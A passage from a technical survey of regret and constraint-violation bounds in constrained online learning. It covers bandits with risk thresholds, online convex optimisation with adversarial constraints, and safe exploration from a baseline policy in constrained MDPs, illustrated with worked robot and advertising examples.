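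Because the comparator is safe in every round, its net risk is never positive. The price is never negative, so S is at most 0 and the proof can drop it. This step fails if the comparator is only safe on average. In future A, suppose the price averaged 2 in the first half and 1 in the second. The plan that always takes the risky action would then have S = 500 × 2 − 500 × 1 = 500, even though its net risks sum to 0.

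With S gone, the two bounds follow from two choices of λ:

1. Setting λ = 0 leaves regret ≤ C√T.
2. Setting λ = violation/(2c√T) gives violation² ≤ 4c√T × (C√T − regret). Regret can be negative, but losses are bounded, so it cannot be further below zero than a constant times T. The right-hand side is therefore at most of order T^(3/2), and the violation is at most of order T^(3/4).

If we ignore constants, the regret after 10,000 rounds is 100 and the total violation is 1,000, an average overshoot of 0.1 per round. Reducing that average to 0.01 takes 100 million rounds.

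The second step is pessimistic because it allows for a learner that beats the comparator by a constant amount in every round. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2026) gives a tighter bound on the violation in a related problem when this case is excluded. If the learner's expected regret, averaged over the run, is not negative, the bound falls from order T^(3/4) to order √T, apart from factors for the number of arms and the difficulty of prediction.

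The basic method comes from *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011), which gives the same √T and T^(3/4) rates for a fixed constraint. The paper also gives a variant with no violation but regret of order T^(3/4). Sun and colleagues noticed that the original analysis still works if the adversary changes the constraint every round.

### EXP4.R: learning from one arm at a time

EXP4.R adds a risk threshold to EXP4, an established algorithm for bandits with expert advice. It gets feedback on only one arm per round, so it uses the usual bandit estimates for both risk and loss.

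In the earlier example with arms A and B, suppose the learner draws B, which has probability 0.15, and sees a loss of 0.3 and a risk of 0.6. It estimates B's loss as 2 and B's risk as 4, and records 0 for A. The second expert recommended B half the time, so its estimated loss is 1 and its estimated risk is 2. The first expert gets 0 for both. The price update is simpler because the weighted average of the experts' estimated risks equals the risk the learner observed: the second expert has weight 0.3, and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

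The theorem sets μ = √(ln N / (T(K + 4))) and δ = 3K, and assumes that some mix of experts is safe in every round. For large enough T, EXP4.R then guarantees:

- expected average regret of O(√(K ln N / T))
- expected average violation of O((K ln N)^(1/4) × T^(−1/4))

Multiplying these by T gives the same √T and T^(3/4) rates as before. The number of experts enters only through its logarithm, so a very long list adds little regret. In versions based on gradient descent, such as the 2011 method, regret grows as a power of N. A long list does add computation, however, because a simple implementation of EXP4.R updates every expert's weight in every round.

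The constants are large. For 4 arms and 262,144 experts, the numbers in the robot test below, the explicit bounds in the proof by Sun and colleagues give the following averages per round:

| Rounds | Bound on average regret | Bound on average violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.08 |

Since risk never exceeds 1, a bound of 0.85 on the overshoot rules out very little. These are worst-case limits, and the algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem alone does not guarantee that risk will stay close to the threshold over a run of 10,000 rounds.

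### EXP4.P.R: a guarantee for a single run

EXP4.R's guarantee holds in expectation, so some runs can be much worse than others. For example, a learner could meet a threshold of 0.1 in expectation with an average risk of 0 in nine runs out of ten and 1 in the tenth.

EXP4.P.R has a guarantee that holds with high probability in a single run. It changes the weight update by subtracting a bonus from each expert's score. The bonus is larger for experts that recommend arms the learner rarely draws, because the estimates for those arms are the least reliable.

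The theorem has a parameter ε, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1/2. With probability at least 1 − ν, for large enough T:

- average regret is O(√(T^(ε−1) × K ln(N/ν)))
- average violation is O(T^(−ε/2) × √(K ln N))

So total regret grows like T^((1+ε)/2) and total violation like T^(1−ε/2). The table shows both for 10,000 rounds, ignoring everything except the power of T.

| ε | Total regret | Total violation |
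|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 158 | 6,310 |
| 0.2 | 251 | 3,981 |
| 1/3 | 464 | 2,154 |
| 0.4 | 631 | 1,585 |
| close to 1/2 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

The trade-off comes from the weight the learner puts on risk. The estimates already fluctuate when the learner draws an unlikely arm, and multiplying an estimated risk by a large weight magnifies the fluctuations. EXP4.P.R limits this by setting δ = K × T^(1/2−ε), which caps the weight at roughly T^ε. A larger ε makes the scores noisier, but with a small ε the weight may be too low to discourage breaches of the threshold.

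No choice of ε matches the rates EXP4.R achieves in expectation, √T for regret and T^(3/4) for violation. Sun and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can achieve both with high probability.

### A simulated robot

Sun and colleagues tested EXP4.R on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal on a two-dimensional map. The map has nine cells, each with a waypoint that is either dangerous (risk 1) or safe (risk 0). The risk at any position is a weighted average of the nine waypoints' risks, with more weight on nearby waypoints. The robot can move up, down, left or right by a small fixed distance. Its reward is how much closer the move brings it to the goal, or 0 if it moves away. The loss is the negative of this reward.

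Each expert assigns one of the four moves to each of the nine waypoints, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 experts. At each position, an expert recommends each move with a probability equal to the combined closeness of the waypoints to which it assigned that move. All experts start with the same weight. The robot returns to its starting position when it reaches the goal or strays too far off the map.

Sun and colleagues report that average risk converged to the threshold while average loss kept falling, and that a lower threshold usually made the loss fall more slowly. EXP4, which has no threshold, reduced the loss faster but found routes through the dangerous middle cell.

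The experiment shows that the penalty on risk can steer a learner around a fixed hazard, but it does not test the adversarial part of the theory because the dangerous cells never move. The robot's earlier moves also affect the contexts it sees later, and regret does not account for this effect. Sun and colleagues used parallel computing to handle the many experts, though they note that a more efficient implementation could use the experts' tree structure.

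### When no plan is safe in every round

Sun and colleagues assume that a safe mix exists, and they have "default conservative, safe decisions" in mind. The assumption requires an option that the adversary cannot make too risky. A warehouse robot that can stop at any time has such an option, and so does an advertiser who can bid nothing. A car on a motorway may not, because stopping can be more dangerous than driving on.

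Even if a safe mix exists, a single bad round can make the comparator much weaker. Suppose the fast expert has a risk of 0.1 in 9,999 rounds and a risk of 1 in one round, with the other numbers as before. Always following it would give no loss and an average risk of about 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.2. But a fixed mix that is safe in the bad round can follow it at most 20% of the time, so the comparator loses 0.4 in each of the 10,000 rounds. Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in general terms in *Cautious Regret Minimization*. They argue that a small breach caused by the adversary could disqualify every comparator, and that the resulting guarantee can be loose.

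If no mix is safe in every round, the theorems of Sun and colleagues guarantee nothing. Their proof still gives a bound against a comparator that breaches the threshold in some rounds, although they do not say so. If the comparator's positive violation is P, the term S can be as large as P times the highest possible price, which is of order √T. The regret bound grows by at most order P√T, so it stays sublinear as long as P grows more slowly than √T. In the example above, always following the fast expert has a positive violation of only 0.8, so the learner's regret is of order √T even against that plan. No learner can meet the threshold if every arm is dangerous too often. For example, if all arms have a risk of 1 in half the rounds, no learner can have an average risk below 0.5.

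Liakopoulos and colleagues instead relax the comparator's constraint. Their comparator must be within the threshold on average over every window of K consecutive rounds (K here is a number of rounds, not of arms). With K = 1 it is safe in every round, and with K = T it only has to be safe over the whole run. For a tuning parameter V between K and T, their algorithm has regret of order √T + KT/V and a violation of order √(VT). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants:

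- a window of 1 with V = 100 gives a regret of 200 and a violation of 1,000
- a window of 100 with V = 1,000 gives a regret of 1,100 and a violation of about 3,160

Both quantities can stay sublinear if the window grows more slowly than T. This does not help in the two-futures game, where the plan that earns 500 breaches the threshold over the first K rounds for every K below 1,000.

A longer window does not always allow a more ambitious plan. In an example by Liakopoulos and colleagues, an advertiser has a budget of 30 for three rounds, or 10 per round, bids the same price per click in each, and receives 10, 0 and 8 clicks. The highest safe bid is 1 if the budget must hold in every round, 2 if it must hold over every two-round window, and 5/3 if it must hold only over the whole run. A bid of 2 keeps each two-round window within its limit of 20 but costs 36 in total, which exceeds the overall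 budget.

Sarkar and Sinha study several versions of the comparator that is safe in every round. Their algorithm predicts reward and risk from the context, so it needs a good prediction model instead of a list of experts. Leaving out the factors for the number of arms and the prediction error, their bounds are:

| What the comparator must satisfy | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk within the threshold in every round | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) |
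| The same, with a safety margin m | T^(3/4) | √T/m, averaged over the run |
| Every action it might take is within the threshold | √T | √T |

The last requirement would exclude the mix that follows the fast expert 20% of the time, since the fast expert's risk of 1 is over the threshold. In return, both bounds improve to √T. Sarkar and Sinha let an adversary choose the contexts, but each arm's expected reward and risk in a given context never change. Sun and colleagues' adversary can make an arm dangerous in a context where it has always been safe.

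## Convex decisions with changing constraints: how small regret and violation can be together

A learner can improve on the T^(3/4) violation of the previous section if its decisions form a convex set and it sees the loss and risk functions after each round. Most of the bounds below also limit the positive violation, in which safe rounds do not offset unsafe ones. The setting is constrained online convex optimisation, and each round has three steps:

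1. The learner picks a point x from a convex set, such as a range of speeds or a list of probabilities over arms.
2. An adversary that has seen x reveals a convex loss function and a convex net-risk function.
3. The learner incurs the loss at x and, if the net risk at x is positive, a breach of that size.

The comparator is the best fixed point that is safe in every round, and the theory assumes that at least one such point exists.

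Suppose a warehouse robot chooses a speed between 0 and 1 metre per second for each stretch of floor, and learns the safe speed limit only afterwards. Its net risk is its speed minus that limit, and its loss is 1 minus its speed. If the limits on three stretches are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the comparator drives at 0.5 throughout. A robot that drives at 0.7 breaches only the second limit, so its positive violation is 0.2. Its regret is −0.6 because it drove faster than the comparator on every stretch.

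In the bounds, D is the width of the decision set and G is the steepest slope that a loss or risk function may have. Both are 1 for the robot. No single breach can exceed G × D, because some safe point is always within distance D.

### From a fixed constraint to a changing one

Mahdavi, Jin and Yang began this line of work with *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, in which the constraint is fixed and known. Their learner could have obeyed it by moving to the nearest permitted point after every step, but finding that point can take a lot of computation, so they allowed breaches instead. That compromise is no longer necessary for a fixed constraint. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025) follows each gradient step on the loss with a step down the slope of the constraint, and proves regret of order √T with no breach in any round.

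A changing constraint is harder because the learner sees it only after choosing. Sinha and Vaze (2024) review earlier results in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*. In 2017, Neely and Yu reduced both regret and violation to √T, but they assumed that some point stays below the threshold by a fixed margin in every round, and their violation bound grows as that margin shrinks. Guo and colleagues removed this assumption in 2022, but their violation bound was T^(3/4) again. Sinha and Vaze's method achieves √T for both quantities, up to a logarithm, without any margin. This refutes the explanation by Liakopoulos and colleagues, who had attributed the difference in bounds to the margin assumption.

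### A weight that grows exponentially

The method first divides all losses and risks by 2GD and replaces negative net risks with zero. It then repeats four steps:

1. Play the current point xₜ and observe the loss and the breach.
2. Add the breach to a running total, Qₜ = Qₜ₋₁ + breach.
3. Form a combined loss, which is the loss plus wₜ times the breach. The weight is wₜ = λ × exp(λQₜ), with λ = 1/(2√T).
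4. Take a gradient step on the combined loss, then return to the nearest point in the decision set.

The fourth step uses AdaGrad, a standard form of online gradient descent that takes smaller steps after steep slopes. Its regret is at most √2 × D × √(sum of squared slopes). This adaptation matters because the weight can make the combined loss very steep, by an amount not known in advance. The weight never falls, unlike the weight on risk in the previous section's primal-dual method, which falls after safe rounds.

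The proof tracks Φ(Q) = exp(λQ) − 1, whose slope at Qₜ is the weight wₜ. Let Rₜ be the regret on the original loss after t rounds, and R′ₜ the regret on the combined loss, both in the rescaled units.

1. Φ curves upwards, so in each round it grows by at most wₜ times the breach. That is exactly the penalty in the combined loss.
2. The comparator never breaches, so its combined loss equals its ordinary loss. Summing over rounds gives Φ(Qₜ) + Rₜ ≤ R′ₜ.
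3. The slope of the combined loss is at most (1 + wₜ)/(2D), and the weights never decrease. AdaGrad's guarantee therefore gives R′ₜ ≤ √t + wₜ√t.

Putting these together and inserting the formula for the weight gives

exp(λQₜ) × (1 − λ√t) + Rₜ ≤ √t + 1

With λ = 1/(2√T), the bracket is at least 1/2, so

½ exp(λQₜ) + Rₜ ≤ √t + 1

This one inequality bounds both quantities. The exponential is positive, so Rₜ is at most √t + 1. The regret can be negative, but in these units it cannot fall below −t/2, so exp(λQₜ) is at most of order T and Qₜ is at most of order √T × ln T. Multiplying by 2GD gives the theorem:

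- regret ≤ 2GD(√t + 1) after every round t
- positive violation ≤ 4GD√T × ln(2(1 + 2T)) over the whole run

The exponential Φ removes the T^(3/4). As in the proof for the previous section's method, the regret may be very negative, so using Q² instead, with a larger weight on the loss to keep regret at √T, would bring back the T^(3/4). With an exponential, taking a logarithm reduces a factor of T to ln T.

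### A slow response to a constant limit

The guarantee allows some strange behaviour. Suppose the robot's limit is 0.2 in all 10,000 rounds. (This example is not from Sinha and Vaze.) Each extra unit of speed reduces the loss by 1 and adds wₜ to the penalty, so the learner drives at full speed until wₜ exceeds 1. The weight starts at 0.005 and reaches 1 only when the total positive violation is about 2,120. Driving at full speed adds 0.8 to the violation each round, so the learner breaks the limit for about 2,650 rounds, more than a quarter of the run, even though the first round revealed the limit.

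The theorem's bound for this run is about 4,240, so it is at most twice the method's worst case. The delay occurs because λ must be small enough to keep the steep slopes from spoiling the regret bound.

Sinha and Vaze tested the method on 284,807 credit card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The loss came from misclassifying legitimate transactions, and the risk came from missing fraud. A small neural network trained online reached an area under the ROC curve of about 0.92, where 1 means ranking every fraud above every legitimate transaction. The positive violation grew more slowly than the number of rounds. But the neural network makes both functions non-convex, so the theorem does not cover this test. Sinha and Vaze also report no results for competing methods on the same data.

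### When the learner does not know how long it will run

The weight formula contains T, so the learner must know the length of the run. The violation bound also depends on the full T, even early in the run. After 100 rounds of a 10,000-round run, the theorem guarantees only that the positive violation is below 4,240, although in the robot example it cannot exceed 100 by then.

*Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) replaces λ with a sequence λₜ that starts at 1/4 and falls slightly faster than 1/√t. A smaller λₜ would weaken the effect of past breaches, so the algorithm also multiplies the running total by λₜ₋₁/λₜ in each round. The algorithm's regret is of order √t and its positive violation is of order √t, up to logarithms, after every round t. The usual alternative is to guess the number of rounds, then double the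 guess and restart whenever the run exceeds it, which discards what the learner has learned.

The logarithmic factors are large enough that, with D = G = 1, the explicit violation bound in the proof exceeds t, and is therefore uninformative, until about round four million. The algorithm can also be slow to react. With the published settings and a constant limit of 0.2, the robot would drive at full speed for roughly 350,000 rounds. The "anytime" guarantee therefore describes how the bound grows but gives no useful protection early on.

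### Remembering every constraint

A simpler method keeps track of the region that satisfies every constraint so far, takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss, and moves to the nearest point in that region. With the constant limit, the robot would breach it only in the first round. Even if the limits keep falling, each breach is at most the latest drop in the lowest limit, so the breaches add up to at most 1 however long the robot runs.

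Vaze and Sinha introduced this method in 2025. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, report that its regret is of order √T and that, for simple shapes such as spheres, its violation does not grow with T. For other shapes, no general bound below √T was known, and many researchers believed that none was possible in two or more dimensions. In March 2026, Balasundaram and colleagues disproved this for two dimensions by proving that the positive violation is at most 4GD × T^(1/3).

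Their proof measures what each breach removes from the permitted region. Suppose the new constraint leaves the learner a distance p outside. Draw a line through the nearest permitted point, at right angles to the direction of the breach, and let w be the length of this line inside the old region. There are two cases:

- If w is small compared with p, the perimeter of the region shrinks by an amount comparable to p. The perimeter is finite to begin with, so breaches of this kind have a total that does not depend on T.
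- If w is large, the perimeter shrinks by about p²/w and the area by at least pw/2. A long cut uses up area and a short one uses up perimeter.

In the second case, if all T breaches are the same size, each is at most of order T^(−2/3), because with larger breaches the region would run out of one or the other. Their total is therefore at most of order T^(1/3).

Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the cumulative constraint violation of OGD+Projection was constant in two dimensions, but by July they had found a counterexample. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) constructs an adversary that forces a violation of order T^((d−1)/(2d)) in d dimensions, which is T^(1/4) for d = 2 and approaches √T as d grows.

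The adversary starts with a disc and uses the losses to lead the learner around its edge. Whenever the learner reaches a chosen point, the next constraint cuts that point off. After one circuit the disc is slightly smaller, and the adversary begins again. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, it makes 100 circuits with 10 cuts each. The learner takes small steps, so it needs about ten rounds to reach the next point. Each cut leaves the learner outside the new constraint by 1/200 of the disc's original radius, so the violations add up to five times that radius.

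In two dimensions, this method's worst-case violation therefore lies between T^(1/4) and T^(1/3). According to the July paper, Sarkar and Sinha (2026) proved that the method's worst-case violation is at most of order √T in any dimension, with no logarithmic factor.

Keeping every past constraint has drawbacks that the bounds do not show. If one stretch of floor has a limit of 0.1, the robot will never again drive faster than 0.1, even if every later limit is 0.9. Regret does not measure this lost speed, because the comparator has to stay at 0.1 too. Under Sinha and Vaze's earlier method, which does not keep past constraints, the robot could speed up again. The projection method also requires the whole region that each constraint permits, whereas theirs uses only the values and slopes at the point it played.

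### Buying less violation with more regret

*Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) lets the learner accept more regret in exchange for less violation. Over T rounds in a fixed number of dimensions d, the learner can choose any β between 1/2 and 1 and get regret of order T^β and violation of order T^(1−β), ignoring logarithmic factors. With β = 3/4 and 10,000 rounds, T^β is 1,000 and T^(1−β) is 10. The general algorithm reduces the problem to choosing among a very large number of experts. Balasundaram and colleagues put its computation at order T^d per round, which is about 100 million operations for 10,000 rounds in two dimensions. If the functions are also smooth, meaning that their slopes change gradually, a gradient method achieves the same trade-off efficiently.

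Strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, allow much stronger guarantees. For these losses, Sinha and Vaze's 2024 method has regret of order log T, but its violation stays near √T. *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (2026) reduces both regret and violation to order log T, with a constant that depends on the dimension. Its algorithm follows a point that moves as little as possible while staying inside the shrinking region. If that point's total loss would exceed the loss of the best fixed point so far, the algorithm jumps to the best fixed point and starts again from there. The robot's loss is linear, so this result does not apply to it.

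### Which lower bounds hold for every algorithm

Sinha and Vaze prove that no algorithm can get both regret and positive violation below order √T when the decision has at least as many dimensions as there are rounds. Each round tests a different coordinate. The learner chooses first, and the adversary then tosses a coin to decide whether that coordinate should have been low or high, so the learner is wrong by order 1/√T on average. Over T rounds, the expected loss and the expected violation are each at least √T/8. Because no coordinate is tested twice, a single point satisfies all the constraints with no loss.

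The robot has only one coordinate, so it would have no new ones left after the first round. For a fixed number of dimensions d, the corresponding bound on violation is only of order √d.

| Lower bound | Algorithms covered | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Regret √T and violation √T | all | at least T |
| Regret √T and violation √d | all | d |
| Violation √T × log T | Sinha and Vaze's 2024 method | 1 |
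| Violation T^((d−1)/(2d)) | gradient descent with projection | d, at least 2 |

None of these rules out an algorithm with regret of order √T and constant violation in two dimensions. The July result shows only that projected gradient descent does not achieve both. Constant violation is possible if there is no loss to minimise. Sinha and Vaze point out that the learner can then always move to the Steiner point of the remaining region, which is a kind of centre. Its total violation in d dimensions is then at most of order √(d log d), however long the run. The adversary in the July construction relies on losses to draw the learner back to the edge of the region.

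### Random limits and a better comparator

So far the comparator has been a point that is safe in every round, which is very restrictive when limits vary at random. Suppose the robot's limit is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The best speed that is safe in every round is 0.2, while a speed of 0.5 is safe on average. If the limits follow a fixed distribution, the impossibility result of Mannor and colleagues does not apply, and the learner may be able to match the performance of the 0.5 speed.

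Earlier algorithms did this only with a safety margin or a related assumption, and a typical violation bound was of order √T/ε for a margin of ε. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, that is 10,000, as large as the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) remove the assumption in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*. They prove expected regret of order √T against the best plan that is safe in expectation, and expected violation of order √T × log T. Bounds of similar order hold with high probability. The losses may change arbitrarily, as long as they do not depend on the random limits. Safe rounds offset unsafe ones in this result.

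The algorithm sets the penalty weight from a running total of net risk, which can fall as well as rise. In older proofs, the margin guaranteed that the total would drift back down if it became large. Yu and colleagues instead subtract enough from the total in each round to cancel the terms that the margin used to control. A modified version handles adversarial limits. It uses the stricter comparator and bounds the positive violation by nearly √T. Neither version requires knowing T in advance.

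### The bounds in numbers

The table compares the growth rates for violation, leaving out constants. All the upper bounds come with regret of order √T.

| Violation | Where it applies | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(3/4) | Sun and colleagues; Guo and colleagues | 1,000 | 31,623 |
| √T × ln T | Sinha and Vaze's 2024 method, any dimension | 921 | 13,816 |
| √T | projection method, any dimension | 100 | 1,000 |
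| T^(1/3) | projection method, two dimensions | 22 | 100 |
| T^(1/4) | lower bound for the projection method, two dimensions | 10 | 32 |

At 10,000 rounds, the logarithm cancels nearly all of the improvement from T^(3/4) to √T. Below about 5,500 rounds, √T × ln T is larger than T^(3/4).

Two of the results have explicit constants. With D = G = 1, Sinha and Vaze's theorem limits the average breach per round to 0.42 over 10,000 rounds and 0.06 over a million. The March bound, which applies only to two-dimensional decisions, limits it to 0.0086 and 0.0004. Only the March bound would be low enough to reassure someone approving a run of 10,000 rounds.

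### Early and clustered breaches

Even a small total violation can come from a run of large violations at the start. The slow robot example shows that such runs arise naturally in methods whose penalty has to build up first.

The projection method is better in this respect. It never breaches the same constraint twice, so a cluster of breaches requires new constraints. In two dimensions, the argument about area and perimeter also limits the number of breaches of size p or more to order (D/p)^(3/2), regardless of the run's length. Large breaches are therefore rare, but they can still occur at the start of the run.

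Sinha and Vaze (2024) bound clusters of violations in a version of the problem without losses. They bound the largest total risk above the threshold over any stretch of consecutive rounds, where rounds below the threshold offset rounds above it. If some fixed point meets the threshold on average over every window of S rounds, this total is at most of order √(ST), or S if that is larger. The algorithm does not need to know S. With windows of 100 rounds and T = 10,000, the bound is on the order of 1,000, which still allows a long bad stretch.

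Preventing all violations requires a limit on how fast the constraints can change. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) assumes that they change slowly and proves zero violation. It measures regret against the best safe point of each round instead of a single fixed point. The regret is of order V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) or V^(1/7) × T^(6/7), depending on the setting, where V measures how much the losses and constraints vary over the run. For V = 1 and T = 10,000 rounds, these are about 464 and 2,683. Even when the constraints change slowly, the learner needs a decision already known to be safe for the first round.

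## Exploring a Markov decision process from a known safe policy

A learner in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) can also start from a baseline policy known to be safe. An adversary still chooses the losses, but the transitions and the distribution of the risks are fixed, though unknown to the learner. The learner must keep expected risk within the threshold in every episode.

Sublinear regret is possible despite the adversarial losses because the adversary has no influence on the risks, so a policy that is safe in one episode is safe in all of them. In the game of Mannor and colleagues, by contrast, the set of safe plans depended on the adversary's moves. Here the learner only has to find out which policies are safe, and the difficulty is doing so without taking too much risk.

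### Saving up before exploring

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies this difficulty in a bandit problem without states. For example, a company earns steady revenue from its default website design and wants to test others, but it can't afford for its total revenue to ever fall below 90% of what the default would have earned by then. In the adversarial version, the default gives a known, fixed reward μ₀ in every round, and an adversary sets the rewards of K alternatives.

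The learner runs an ordinary bandit algorithm but sometimes overrules it. Before each round, it checks whether its total reward would still meet the requirement if that round gave no reward. If so, it follows the algorithm, and otherwise it plays the default. Suppose the default gives a reward of 0.5 and the requirement is 0.45 per round. Each default round then adds 0.05 to the learner's surplus, and an alternative that gives no reward reduces the surplus by 0.45. The learner plays the default nine times and can try an alternative in round ten. If that gives no reward, it needs nine more default rounds before the next attempt.

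Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret after n rounds is at most t₀ + R(n). Here R(n) is the bandit algorithm's own regret bound, and t₀ is the last round t for which

f × μ₀ × t ≤ R(t) + μ₀

where f is the fraction of revenue that the company can afford to lose. The left side is the shortfall the company allows after t rounds. The right side is the most by which the learner could have fallen behind the default, plus one round's reward. After round t₀ the allowance always covers the worst case, so the learner never needs the default again.

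The length of this wait depends heavily on constants. With four alternatives, f = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, t₀ would be about 2,200 rounds if R(t) were √(Kt ln K). The algorithm that Wu and colleagues use has a proven bound of 7√(Kt ln K) × ln(4t²/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With this bound and δ = 0.05, t₀ is about 197 million. The learner can explore long before then, as the attempt in round ten shows, but the theorem does not rule out that it will occasionally need the default until round 197 million.

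Halving f roughly quadruples t₀, because the allowance grows like t and the regret like √t. So the extra regret is of order 1/(fμ₀)². If the rewards follow fixed distributions, a similar method has extra regret of order only 1/(fμ₀), and Wu and colleagues show that no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. They left open whether the larger extra regret against an adversary is unavoidable.

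This problem is easier than a CMDP for two reasons. First, the requirement concerns the reward itself, so a learner that finds better rewards also builds up slack. Second, the learner can use slack from one round to explore in a later one. When the threshold applies to each episode separately, slack doesn't carry over, so the learner has to balance exploration with caution within a single episode.

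### Policies as points in a convex set

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm, Safe Optimistic Policy Search (S-OPS), that explores from a known safe policy. S-OPS describes each policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how likely the policy is to visit each state, take each action there and move to each next state.

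Describing a policy by its occupancy measure makes expected risk linear. Suppose a robot turns left at a junction with probability p and then drives fast with probability r. If driving fast in the left corridor has a risk of 0.5, the expected risk is 0.5 × p × r. Because this is a product, the pairs (p, r) that meet a threshold do not form a convex set. But if q is the probability that the robot both turns left and drives fast, the expected risk is 0.5q. Expected loss is linear in the same way. The safe occupancy measures therefore form a convex set, and the learner can use online convex optimisation.

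After each episode, S-OPS estimates the loss of every state-action pair it visited, using the usual bandit estimate but with a high estimate of the visit's probability because the transitions are unknown. It then lowers the occupancy measure's entries for pairs with high estimated losses, much as other algorithms lower the weights of bad experts, and moves to the nearest occupancy measure in a permitted set.

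Ideally the permitted set would contain exactly the safe policies, but the learner does not know which those are. So for each state-action pair it keeps the average risk observed so far and an error bound of

√(4 ln(T × states × actions × thresholds / δ) / N)

where N is the number of visits. Risks lie between 0 and 1, so the learner caps the error at 1. For 10 states, 4 actions, one threshold, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the error stays at 1 for the first 63 visits. It is about 0.80 after 100 visits and 0.08 after 10,000. The learner keeps similar error bounds for the transition probabilities.

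The permitted set is optimistic. It includes every occupancy measure that would meet the threshold under some plausible set of transitions if each risk were as low as the data plausibly allow. Almost any policy qualifies at the start, and the set shrinks as data come in, but with high probability it always contains every safe policy, including the best one. The candidates that S-OPS picks from the set therefore have regret of order √T against the best safe policy, even though the losses are adversarial and even while the risk estimates are poor. Some of these candidates are unsafe, however, so the learner cannot simply play them.

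### A coin toss that keeps the average safe

Before each episode, S-OPS computes a pessimistic estimate w of the candidate's risk. It multiplies the highest plausible risk of each state-action pair by the highest plausible probability of visiting that pair, then adds up the results. It caps the total at the number of steps L, since no episode can have a higher risk.

The learner then tosses a biased coin. With probability λ it follows the baseline for the whole episode, and otherwise it follows the candidate. (Here λ is a probability, not the price on risk of earlier sections.) Let α be the threshold and β the baseline's expected risk. The episode's expected risk is at most λβ + (1 − λ)w, and setting this equal to α gives

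λ = (w − α)/(w − β)

If w is at or below α, the learner does not need the baseline and sets λ to 0. If there are several thresholds, it computes λ for each one that w exceeds and uses the largest.

The table shows how often the learner must play the baseline when the threshold is 1.

| Pessimistic risk w of the candidate | Baseline with risk 0.8 | Baseline with risk 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 56% |
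| 1.5 | 71% | 38% |
| 1.2 | 50% | 20% |
| 1.1 | 33% | 11% |
| 1.05 | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A safer baseline leaves more room for the candidate, so the learner collects data faster, which lowers w. The difference is greatest in the first episode, when the learner has no data and must set w to L. If that episode has 10 steps, the learner tries something new with a probability of about 2% when the baseline has risk 0.8, and about 8% with the safer baseline.

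Even 2% is enough to start. If the learner waited until it could prove a candidate policy safe, it might wait forever, because the baseline may never visit the states the learner needs to learn about. The coin toss lets the learner gather data on a candidate before proving it safe. Stradi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, the expected risk stays within the threshold in every episode.

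### What a small margin costs

The best safe policy usually has a risk of exactly α, the maximum allowed. The learner's pessimistic estimate of that risk stays slightly above α however much data it has, so the learner never completely stops using the baseline.

A rough calculation bounds the number of episodes that use the baseline. Let d = α − β be the baseline's safety margin, and suppose the pessimistic estimate in episode t exceeds the threshold by 1/√t. Then λ is at most 1/(d√t), and the expected number of baseline episodes is at most about 2√T/d. Over 10,000 episodes, this bound is about 1,000 for d = 0.2 and 250 for d = 0.8. The baseline may perform badly, so each of these episodes can add as much as L to the regret.

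The original regret bound for S-OPS was weaker than this calculation suggests. For a margin d below 1, Stradi and colleagues proved a bound of order √T/d². Zuo and Stradi have since shown that the same algorithm achieves regret of order √T/d. With a margin of 0.1, this reduces the factor multiplying √T from 100 to 10.

The older proof assumed throughout that the learner might run the candidate in as few as d/L of the episodes. The new one uses a consequence of the mixing rule:

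λ × d ≤ (1 − λ) × (w − α)

The left side measures how much the learner relies on the baseline. The right side is the excess in the pessimistic estimate, weighted by the probability of running the candidate. Every run of the candidate yields data that reduce later estimates, so the right side adds up to only about √T over the whole learning process. Dividing by d gives the bound.

### Looking for a safer baseline first

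The baseline someone hands to the learner may have a much smaller margin than the best available policy. It may also only appear to. Zuo and Stradi require just an upper bound on the baseline's risk, so d can be small because nobody has measured the baseline carefully. S-OPS keeps paying for a small d in every later episode. Zuo and Stradi's own algorithm, MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search), therefore begins by searching for a safer baseline. It ignores the losses while it does so, and repeats these steps:

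1. Find the policy with the largest margin under the lowest plausible risks. With high probability, this optimistic margin is at least the Slater margin ρ.
2. If the given baseline's margin is at least half the optimistic margin, keep that baseline and stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the new policy's margin under the highest plausible risks. If this is at least half the optimistic margin, adopt the new policy as the baseline and stop.
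4. Otherwise, mix the new policy with the given baseline by the same coin toss as in S-OPS. Once the coin has selected the new policy, update the estimates and return to step 1.

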